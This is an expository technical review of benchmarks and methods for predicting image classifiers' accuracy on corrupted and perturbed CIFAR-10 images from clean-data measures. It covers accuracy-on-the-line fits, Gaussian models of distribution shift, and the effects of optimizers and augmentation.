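# Predicting accuracy on corrupted and perturbed images from in-distribution measures

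## The two benchmarks and the quantities to predict

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Its accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly. Researchers usually measure accuracy on pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, and that figure can be a poor guide to accuracy on noisy, blurred or foggy ones. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, error rises from 22 percent on the usual test images to 64 percent on artificially degraded versions of them.

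Testing a classifier on degraded images with known labels shows directly how much accuracy it loses, but such images are often unavailable before the classifier goes into use. Researchers have therefore looked for generalization measures, which are numbers computed from the trained network and clean data that might predict the loss. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) tested forty such measures on thousands of small networks. It extended a benchmark that Yiding Jiang and colleagues had built in 2020 for clean images to altered ones, which came from two public test sets, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P.

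### CIFAR-10 and its splits

Both sets derive from CIFAR-10, which holds colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: plane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Nakai and colleagues use 40,000 of the training images for training and the other 10,000 for validation. Each run's random seed determines the split. A run here means one trained network, defined by its seed and its hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, that the experimenter chooses before training.

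Training adjusts the network's weights using only the 40,000 images. The validation and test images are both clean and new to the network, so accuracy should be similar on the two sets. Anyone comparing runs can use validation accuracy, but clean test accuracy is part of some of the quantities to predict, so using it to forecast them would include part of the answer in the forecast.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write $P_{tr}(X,Y)$ for the probability distribution of training images $X$ with their labels $Y$, and $P_{te}(X,Y)$ for the distribution of test images and labels. Test data are in-distribution when the two distributions are equal and out-of-distribution when they differ. Clean validation and test images of CIFAR-10 count as in-distribution. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P are out-of-distribution, or shifted, test sets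 because they change the images while keeping the same ten classes.

Covariate shift means that the images change while the relation between image and label stays the same. The term fits mild corruptions well enough, since a slightly blurred frog is still a frog, but it may well not fit severe ones. Nakai and colleagues use it as a working label and did not formally check the condition. *Seq-to-Final* (2024), a benchmark that also alters CIFAR images, uses only a little noise because it found that large corruptions made the images impossible to classify, even for a model with plenty of training examples. Part of the accuracy lost on badly damaged images is therefore lost by every network, and no measure could use that part to distinguish between networks.

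### CIFAR-10-C: fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, designed the two benchmarks for ImageNet and released CIFAR-10 editions alongside. For CIFAR-10-C they passed the clean test images through 15 image-processing algorithms, each of which imitates a familiar kind of damage:

| Group | Corruption types |
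|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Gaussian noise can occur in low light, for example, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Each corruption type has five severities, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as running "from negligible to pulverizing". Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each image gets a different fog cloud, for instance. The corruptions do not change an image's label. According to the dataset's download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the first 10,000 images in each file are the test set at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the test set at severity 5, and all the files share one label file.

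Fifteen corruption types at five severities make 75 combinations, or cells, and 750,000 images, all versions of the same 10,000 photographs. The release also contains four spare types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), one for each group, which bring the total to 19 types and 950,000 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the spare types for tuning a method before the actual test. Hendrycks and colleagues average over the 15 main types, while *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) mentions 19 types but names only the main 15. Two published "CIFAR-10-C accuracies" may therefore be computed on different images.

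To get a single figure, write $a_{c,s}$ for a network's accuracy on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The usual shifted accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is the plain mean over the cells:

$$A_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} a_{c,s}$$

On ImageNet, researchers instead divide a network's summed error on each corruption type by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet's error, averaged over severities, ranges from 56.5 percent under brightness changes to 92.3 percent under impulse noise. Hendrycks and colleagues omit this correction for CIFAR-10-C. In their experiments on that benchmark, four network designs with standard training had average errors between 26.9 and 30.8 percent. The AugMix training method, which mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image, lowered the range to between 10.9 and 15.0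 percent.

That improvement would mean little if the AugMix networks had trained on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training for this reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlaps with the benchmark from their recipe, such as changes of contrast and brightness. Such training could also undermine forecasts. A measure that ranks ordinary networks correctly might fail on a network that has trained on noisy images, because the noise cells are no longer new to it.

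### CIFAR-10-P: sequences of small changes

CIFAR-10-P contains short image sequences, each starting from one test photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich use ten perturbation types: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and change of scale. In most of them, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the previous one. For example, a translation sequence shifts the picture sideways one pixel at a time. In the two noise types, the first frame is the clean image, and every later frame is that same clean image with new faint noise added. The noise sequences also come in stronger versions, so CIFAR-10-P has difficulty levels too.

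The original purpose of the clips was to test whether a network's output stays steady. For this Hendrycks and Dietterich define the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames that receive different predicted classes. With $m$ clips of $n$ frames each, and $f(x)$ for the class that network $f$ outputs on frame $x$,

$$FP = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

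where the bracket counts 1 for a change of class and 0 otherwise. Noise frames have no natural order, so in noise clips they compare each frame with the clean first frame.

Suppose that a network outputs truck, car, truck, truck on four frames of a truck. The predictions differ in two of the three neighbouring pairs, which gives a flip probability of 2/3. If each later frame is compared with the first instead, one of the three differs, which gives 1/3. Accuracy over the four frames is 3/4. Only accuracy depends on the true label, so a network that outputs "frog" for everything has a flip probability of zero.

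VGG-19 is less accurate than ResNet-18 on corrupted images, but its predictions are steadier on perturbed ones. On the ImageNet versions of the benchmarks, scores are scaled so that AlexNet gets 100, and lower is better. VGG-19 has a mean corruption error of 88.9, compared with 84.7 for ResNet-18, and a mean flip rate of 66.9, compared with 72.8.

Nakai and colleagues predict ordinary accuracy on the CIFAR-10-P frames and treat flip probability as a side statistic. They compute flip probability from neighbouring frames even in noise clips, so their values for noise are not comparable with the original ones. Their main correlations use only one CIFAR-10-P cell, Gaussian noise at severity 3, with 10,000 clips of 31 frames, so "accuracy on CIFAR-10-P" in those correlations is not an average that includes blur, snow and rotation. Where a run has results for several cells, they take the unweighted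 mean of the cell values.

One cell of this kind has 310,000 frames, but it does not carry the information of 310,000 separate test images. All 31 frames of a clip show the same photograph. If a network mistakes that particular cat for a dog on frame 5, it will probably do so on frame 6. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an idea of the effect: with $N$ clips of $T$ frames and an average correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes on two frames of one clip, the effective number of independent images is

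$$\frac{NT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

At an assumed correlation of 0.9, the 310,000 frames carry about as much information as 11,000 independent images. The standard error of a measured accuracy of 80 percent is then about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.07 if all the frames were treated as independent. Differences of a few tenths of a point between two runs could therefore be due to chance, even if they look reliable under the assumption of independence.

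The average itself is not distorted, because all clips in a cell have equal length and each source photograph therefore has equal weight in the mean over frames. Resampling whole clips, a procedure called the block bootstrap, would correct the uncertainty estimate, but Nakai and colleagues list this as work they have not done. CIFAR-10-C has a milder form of the same problem, since each photograph appears in all 75 cells.

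### Three gaps and one accuracy

Every run has three accuracies: $A_{\text{train}}$ on its training images, $A_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean test images and $A_{\text{shift}}$ on a shifted test set. Researchers have used four targets computed from these accuracies.

- Shifted accuracy is $A_{\text{shift}}$ itself.
- The clean gap is $A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{clean}}$, the classical measure of overfitting.
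- The clean-to-shifted drop is $A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{shift}}$. It compares clean and altered versions of the same photographs. Nakai and colleagues write it OODTestGap.
- The train-to-shifted gap is $A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{shift}}$, or OODGenGap in their notation.

Adding and subtracting clean accuracy ties the gaps together:

$$A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{shift}} = (A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{clean}}) + (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{shift}})$$

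The train-to-shifted gap is the clean gap plus the clean-to-shifted drop. A measure that tracks ordinary overfitting, and carries no information about noise or blur, can therefore still correlate with the train-to-shifted gap through the clean gap. Success at predicting the drop is harder to explain this way, so Nakai and colleagues report both targets.

The targets can also disagree about which network is best. Take three invented runs, with all figures in percent or percentage points:

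| Run | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Clean gap | Clean-to-shifted drop | Train-to-shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 94 | 74 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| B | 90 | 86 | 70 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 73 | 10 | 17 | 27 |

From best to worst, the runs rank A, C, B by shifted accuracy. They rank B, A, C by train-to-shifted gap and B, C, A by drop, where smaller is better for both. Run B has the smallest gaps even though it classifies the fewest altered images correctly, because its training and test accuracies are also the lowest. A network that labels every image "frog" would score about 10 percent on all three sets of images, so its gaps would be close to zero.

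Clean accuracy, with higher taken as better, ranks the runs A, C, B. This ranking is correct for all three pairs of runs if the target is shifted accuracy, for one pair if it is the train-to-shifted gap, and for none if it is the drop. The clean gap, with smaller taken as better, orders all three pairs correctly for the train-to-shifted gap but only one for shifted accuracy. Whether a predictor works therefore depends on the target, and a claim that some measure "predicts robustness" is incomplete unless it specifies one.

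The same reversal appears in the history of ImageNet models. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined both a mean corruption error and a relative version, which first subtracts each network's clean error and so measures the drop. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent and mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative version rose from 100 to 105.0. ResNet-50 was much more accurate on corrupted images, yet its decline from its own clean level was slightly worse than AlexNet's. They concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness came from progress in clean accuracy.

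How much the choice matters depends on the pool of runs. In the invented example, A and C both have perfect training accuracy, so the train-to-shifted gap ranks them in the same order as shifted accuracy does. Only B, with 90 percent training accuracy, breaks the agreement. Nakai and colleagues warn that minimizing the train-to-shifted gap can favour a run with lower accuracy everywhere. In their main selection experiment, however, they kept only runs whose average cross-entropy on the training images was at most 0.01. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A wrongly classified image has a correct-class probability of at most one half, so it adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the sum that is averaged. An average of 0.01 therefore allows at most 1.44 percent wrong answers, and training accuracies in that pool can differ by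 at most 1.44 points. The gap can then reverse the order of two runs only if their shifted accuracies are within 1.44 points of each other. This limit does not hold without the filter, and it does not hold for the drop even with the filter, because clean accuracy can still vary.

### Forecasting, ranking and choosing

Even with the target fixed, "predicting" can mean three things. Forecasting means estimating a run's accuracy, such as 73 percent on CIFAR-10-C, and is naturally scored by the error in percentage points. Ranking means ordering a set of runs without estimating their accuracies. Choosing means picking one run to use, and is judged only by how good that run is.

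Predicting shifted accuracy closely does not guarantee ranking the runs correctly, or vice versa. Suppose someone forecasts shifted accuracies of 73 for A, 74 for C and 70 for B. Each forecast is within a point of the true value, but they rank C above A, the best run. Subtracting 30 points from clean accuracy gives forecasts of 64 for A, 60 for C and 56 for B, which are off by 10 to 14 points but rank the runs correctly.

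Most measures can only be used to rank runs or choose among them. Sharpness measures, for example, reflect how much the training loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. A sharpness of 0.3 is not an accuracy, and predicting accuracy from it would require a formula fitted on runs with known shifted results. Nakai and colleagues therefore test the measures first for ranking, using rank correlation and the direction of differences between pairs of runs, and then for choosing among runs.

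When the task is to choose a run, they score the choice by normalized regret, which is the difference between the chosen run and the best one, divided by the difference between the best and the worst. Using clean accuracy to choose among the three invented runs selects A. The normalized regret is then 0 when the target is shifted accuracy, 6/7 (about 0.86) when it is the train-to-shifted gap, and 1, the worst possible value, when it is the drop.

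### What information a predictor may use

A comparison between predictors is fair only if they use the same information. Yu and colleagues sort methods of out-of-distribution evaluation by whether they need labelled test data, unlabelled test data or no test data. Here it helps to split the last group by whether clean validation labels are available, which gives four categories.

Under the **training-data-only** budget, the predictor may use the network, its training images and their labels. The calibration measures in the study by Nakai and colleagues need the labels because they compare a network's confidence with its actual accuracy. The weakness of this budget is that when a network fits its training images almost perfectly, its results on them provide little information, because training accuracy is near 100 percent for good and bad runs alike. Measures such as sharpness or the size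 of the weights are attempts to extract more information from the same material.

**Clean validation labels.** Here the predictor may also use accuracy or loss on the 10,000 images set aside from training. This information is usually easy to get, so a more elaborate measure should predict at least as well as validation accuracy before anyone adopts it. Nakai and colleagues allow validation accuracy and loss as baselines, but their main predictors may not use the clean test set or anything in CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-10-P.

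**Unlabelled shifted images.** Someone with unlabelled foggy pictures can run the network on them and look at its outputs. Yu and colleagues describe methods that rely on the network's confidence, on the agreement between several networks, or on the distance between training and test images in the network's internal representation. Some of these methods estimate the accuracy itself. Nakai and colleagues did not compare such methods directly with measures computed from clean data. The comparison would favour the methods Yu and colleagues describe, because they use images from the shift in question.

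**Labelled shifted images.** With labels for the shifted images, one can test every run directly, so there is nothing to predict. Researchers still use these labels for reference. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) selected models in two ways, by accuracy on validation data from the training domains and by an "oracle" with access to test-domain data. In the benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, the oracle is the run with the smallest train-to-shifted gap, and it has zero regret.

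Prediction is still needed when the labels come from a different shift than the one of interest. One can then find which measure predicts accuracy well on the labelled shift and apply it to the other. Nakai and colleagues tried this in both directions between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, but both shifts were forms of Gaussian noise at severity 3. They leave harder transfers, such as noise to fog or blur to JPEG compression, for later work.

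## Predicting from clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the baseline that any other predictor has to beat. It predicts accuracy in fog and snow very well but accuracy under Gaussian noise poorly. Nakai and colleagues used Gaussian noise for their main CIFAR-10-P correlations.

### Fitting the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested clean accuracy as a predictor on a large scale. They trained many models on one dataset, measured each model's accuracy on a clean and a shifted test set, and plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model. If the points lie close to a rising line, clean accuracy nearly determines accuracy on the shifted set.

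Their pool included about 1,900 models trained on CIFAR-10. Most were convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, from families such as ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. Others were older methods that work directly on pixel values, such as nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression. The CIFAR-10-C part of the study alone has almost 40,000 evaluations, including those of networks saved partway through training.

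Before fitting a line, they applied the probit transform to both axes. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below $z$. The probit transform is the inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, and it turns an accuracy of 50 percent into 0, 84.1 percent into 1 and 97.7 percent into 2. Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so a straight line through them must fail somewhere, whereas probit values have no limit. The fitted relation is

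$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) + b$$

with slope $a$ and intercept $b$. The quality of the fit is $R^2$, the share of the variance in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of photographs for the same ten classes, the transform raised $R^2$ from 0.98 to almost 1.

The probit transform is convenient but may not reflect a deeper law. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, instead fitted two straight line segments to the accuracies of 66 ImageNet models and got an $R^2$ of 0.997, compared with 0.998 for the probit line.

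Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, reused the CIFAR-10 models and published the fitted lines for two corruptions, pooled over all five severities. Fog has a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, and snow has 0.762 and −0.289. A network with 95 percent clean accuracy should therefore get about 87 percent in fog and 83 percent in snow. (Their own method estimates such lines without shifted labels, from how often pairs of networks agree.)

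### Which shifts follow it

The fits of Miller and colleagues range from nearly perfect to weak:

| Shifted test set | What changes | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | new photographs, same collection method | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | new photographs, same collection method | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CINIC-10 | photographs from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| STL-10 | photographs from another source | 0.995 | 456 |
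| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, same collection method | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS | satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | wildlife cameras at new sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, trained from scratch | wildlife cameras at new sites | 0.536 | 63 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.40 | not listed |
| CIFAR-10-C fog | corruption | 0.990 | 790 |
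| CIFAR-10-C brightness | corruption | 0.940 | 519 |
| Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 | corruption | 0.44 | not listed |

For eight of the 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, clean and corrupted accuracy fell close to a line, with $R^2$ of about 0.94 or more. These were fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic stretching, spatter and saturation. The usual CIFAR-10-C average includes only six of them, because spatter and saturation are spare types. Several other types showed no linear relationship, and Gaussian noise was among the worst. The same corruptions followed a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues could not explain the difference. A good fit on the ImageNet version of a corruption is therefore only weak evidence of a good fit on the CIFAR-10 version.

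Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, also found a weak fit for Gaussian noise. They give the $R^2$ for accuracy as 0.39 in the text and 0.18 in one table, but either value leaves most of the variation unexplained. They report that on shifts of this kind, networks with clean accuracies between about 92 and 95 percent had shifted accuracies anywhere from 10 to 50 percent.

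Another experiment by Miller and colleagues is more relevant to comparing runs that differ only in hyperparameters. They varied the depth of ResNets from 18 to 101 layers, the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to 10, and the momentum and weight decay over similarly wide ranges. They also tested networks after each of 350 passes through the data, and trained networks on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images. On CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10-C fog, all these changes moved networks along the existing line and rarely off it.

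A high $R^2$ can still mislead, because it depends on how widely the models in the pool vary in accuracy. Suppose networks scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 0.08 on the probit scale, which is about 2 percentage points for a network near 80 percent accuracy. If the line's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8, as they might in a pool ranging from poor pixel-based classifiers to good networks, $R^2$ is 0.99. In a pool of similar networks whose predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same scatter gives an $R^2$ of 0.61. Clean accuracy can therefore separate good models from bad ones almost perfectly and still be a mediocre guide to which of twenty good models is best.

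### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why there should be a line at all. The model has two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An image is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, which follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\sigma^2 I$, so all $d$ numbers vary equally and independently around their means. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ outputs the sign of the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$.

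The classifier is right whenever $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity is Gaussian with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The shift now replaces $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Putting these into the same formula gives

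$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last term is the deviation from it, and it is small because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the deviation is at most

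$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Miller and colleagues simulated the model with $d = 100{,}000$, $\sigma = 10^{-1.5}$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The bound that holds with 95 percent probability is then 0.14 on the probit scale, or about 4 percentage points for a classifier near 80 percent accuracy. The argument requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier, because an adversary who chooses the direction after seeing $\theta$ can push that classifier far off the line.

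Real pixel values do not vary equally and independently, so the next step is to replace $\sigma^2 I$ by a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the shift leaves the means alone and changes the covariance to $\Sigma'$, the two transformed accuracies are

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma'\theta}}$$

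There is a common line through the origin only if $\theta^\top\Sigma'\theta$ is the same multiple of $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$ for every classifier. That is true when the shift rescales the whole covariance, $\Sigma' = \gamma^2\Sigma$, and the slope is then $1/\gamma$. Adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every pixel gives $\Sigma' = \Sigma + s^2 I$ instead, and

$$\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma'\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta} = 1 + s^2\,\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$$

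This ratio differs from classifier to classifier unless $\Sigma$ is itself a multiple of $I$.

In an invented example with two features, the coarse feature has class means of ±1 and variance 1, and the fine feature has class means of ±0.1 and variance 0.01. A classifier that uses only the coarse feature has a probit value of 1/1 = 1, and one that uses only the fine feature has 0.1/0.1 = 1, so both have a clean accuracy of 84.1 percent. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to each feature lowers the coarse classifier's probit value to $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$, an accuracy of 81.4 percent, and the fine classifier's to $0.1/\sqrt{0.26} = 0.20$, an accuracy of 57.8 percent. If the noise instead increased each feature's variance by a quarter, both classifiers would have an accuracy of 81.4 percent.

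Photographs resemble this case. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so broad patterns of light and dark vary much more than pixel-level detail. Equal noise in every pixel therefore obscures the detail first. Miller and colleagues tested the prediction by adding two kinds of Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. $R^2$ was 0.44 with independent noise in every pixel and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images.

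The algebra also shows that, in this example, a measure computed without noisy images could tell apart two classifiers that clean accuracy cannot. The ratio $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$ can be computed from the weights and clean data alone, and it is 1 for the coarse classifier and 100 for the fine one. Whether a similar measure works for deep networks is an empirical question.

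Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explain why accuracy on foggy images falls so close to a line when plotted against clean accuracy, even though fog does not simply rescale the pixel covariance. Kim and colleagues offer a partial answer by applying the theory to the features a network computes just before its final linear step. For Gaussian noise, they compared the class means and covariances of these features on clean and noisy images. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that only the scale had changed. Across architectures, the average was 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances.

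They then recomputed, from the noisy images, the averages that the networks' normalization layers use to rescale internal signals. The similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and $R^2$ for accuracy rose to 0.99. The theoretical slope, calculated from the change in scale, was 0.751, and the fitted slope was 0.758. These results are good support for the Gaussian account, but recomputing the averages requires unlabelled noisy images, so a predictor limited to clean data can't use this method.

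### From a line to a forecast

Suppose the fitted line is $\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}) = 0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) - 0.6$ and a network has a clean accuracy of 95 percent. The probit of 0.95 is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.6 gives 0.880, and $\Phi(0.880)$ is 0.811, so the predicted accuracy on shifted images is about 81 percent. If the network actually classifies 77 percent of them correctly, the prediction was about 4 percentage points too high.

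Making such a forecast requires knowing the line's slope and intercept, and fitting them normally takes labelled shifted images for at least some networks. Ranking the networks requires only knowing that the line rises, because any rising line puts them in order of clean accuracy.

The signed residual is observed minus forecast accuracy, here −4 points. Effective robustness is the same difference when the line comes from networks with ordinary training. Miller and colleagues take the term from earlier work by Taori and colleagues on ImageNet. With $\hat{A}(\cdot)$ for the forecast from that baseline line,

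$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shift}} - \hat{A}(A_{\text{clean}})$$

The fit should exclude networks trained with a new method, because they would pull the line towards themselves and make their advantage look smaller.

A network can have positive effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Miller and colleagues point out that a mixture of a trained network and random guessing lies above the line. Suppose a network has 95 percent clean and 81.1 percent shifted accuracy, and we replace a random half of its answers with uniform guesses among ten classes. The mixture has 52.5 percent clean and 45.5 percent shifted accuracy. At that clean accuracy, the line predicts only 29.3 percent shifted accuracy, so the mixture has an effective robustness of 16 points, although it is much worse than the original network on both test sets.

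The signs of the residuals can reveal problems that their average conceals. In this invented pool, three runs had plain training and two trained on images with added noise:

| Run | Training | Clean accuracy | Forecast | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | plain | 95 | 81.1 | 77 | −4.1 |
| E | plain | 93 | 76.7 | 73 | −3.7 |
| F | plain | 91 | 72.8 | 70 | −2.8 |
| G | with noise | 94 | 78.8 | 83 | +4.2 |
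| H | with noise | 92 | 74.7 | 79 | +4.3 |

The average residual is only −0.4, but every plain run falls below the line and every noise-trained run falls above it, so the pool follows two lines. Ranking the runs by clean accuracy gives the correct order within each kind of training, but gets three of the six pairs between kinds wrong. Choosing the run with the highest clean accuracy would select D, which is six points worse than G.

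If all the residuals in a pool have the same sign, the line was probably fitted to a different population of networks. This is a milder problem, because a new intercept will correct most of the forecasts without changing the ranking. If the signs instead depend on clean accuracy, for example positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, the true relation is curved.

A line for shifted accuracy also determines the clean-to-shifted drop. On the invented line, the drop is 13.9 points at a clean accuracy of 95 percent, 19.0 at 90 percent, 24.5 at 60 percent and 22.6 at 50 percent. Among reasonably accurate networks, higher clean accuracy thus goes with a smaller drop, but the relation reverses lower down. For a network off the line, the drop is

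$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{shift}} = \big(A_{\text{clean}} - \hat{A}(A_{\text{clean}})\big) - \text{residual}$$

If two networks have equal clean accuracy, any difference in their drops therefore comes from their residuals. Once clean accuracy is accounted for, the residual is all that other measures can explain.

### Optimizers, augmentation and pretraining

An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's weights based on its errors on the training images. Naganuma and colleagues compared five optimizers on more than 20,000 models. Adam and RMSProp are adaptive, meaning that they adjust the step size separately for each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum and Nesterov momentum are non-adaptive. A setting called $\epsilon$ controls how adaptive Adam is. Very large values turn it into an ordinary momentum method, so Naganuma and colleagues kept $\epsilon$ in a range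 where Adam stays adaptive.

Models trained with adaptive and non-adaptive optimizers did not differ significantly in clean performance. On shifted data, the best model from an adaptive optimizer was worse in 10 of 12 tasks. When Naganuma and colleagues matched models with the same clean performance, the non-adaptive ones did better on shifted data in 11 of 12 tasks. Predictions from clean accuracy alone miss this consistent difference because they are the same for models with equal clean accuracy.

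Those counts come from a main comparison that covered text and changes of visual style, location and background. Naganuma and colleagues ran CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P only as supplementary experiments, so the counts do not measure how much the optimizer matters under noise or blur. The counts also conflict somewhat with the CIFAR-10 results of Miller and colleagues, where changes in optimization settings moved networks along the line. On some datasets shifted accuracy rose at a steady rate with clean accuracy, while on others the gains grew or shrank as clean accuracy rose.

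Augmentation, randomly altering training images, has a more direct link to corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun and colleagues (2021) trained a series of CIFAR-10 models, each with an augmentation scheme built on a single basic transformation. They argue that augmented images that only resemble a test corruption can improve benchmark scores considerably, even when training excludes the exact corruption. Removing operations that overlap with the test corruptions, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for AugMix, may therefore not fully separate training from test.

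The Gaussian model shows how this can happen with little change in clean accuracy. Suppose that a linear classifier learns by minimizing squared error and that each training image receives fresh noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $t^2$ per feature. The noise is independent of the image, so the expected error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta^\top(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta^\top x)^2\big] + t^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

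Training with noise is thus the same as training on clean images with a penalty on large weights. A classifier needs large weights to exploit a feature with small values, so the penalty moves it from the fine feature to the coarse one. For the two features used above, the best weights give these accuracies, with test noise of variance 0.25:

| Variance of the training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise |
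|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 | 64.9 |
| 0.01 | 91.0 | 70.4 |
| 0.25 | 85.2 | 82.0 |

Adding a little noise during training lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raises accuracy under noise by 5.5 points. In a real pool, where clean accuracies vary by a point or two anyway, such a classifier would appear above the line. Over the whole table the relation is inverse, so choosing by clean accuracy picks the worst classifier for noisy images. Miller and colleagues found the corresponding effect in their own simulation, where the linear models with a stronger penalty on the squared weights did best under independent noise.

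Training on other data can also move a model off the line, though it often does not. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 stayed on the same CIFAR-10.2 line as networks trained from scratch. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training lay above that line. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and weight decay, a setting that penalizes large weights, also seemed to move the pretrained networks off their line.

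### Disputes about natural shifts

Natural shifts, such as a new hospital or camera site, involve new photographs rather than altered versions of existing ones. The evidence for a linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy under these shifts is more contested.

In the study by Miller and colleagues, clean accuracy fails most clearly as a predictor on Camelyon17-WILDS, where networks look for tumours in tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95 percent clean accuracy scored between about 50 percent, which is chance for two classes, and 95 percent on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten random seeds left $R^2$ at 0.39. Training with random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals, raised it to 0.77, and averaging those models over seeds raised it to 0.95. However, all the models trained this way had high clean accuracy, so the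 result may not extend to weaker ones.

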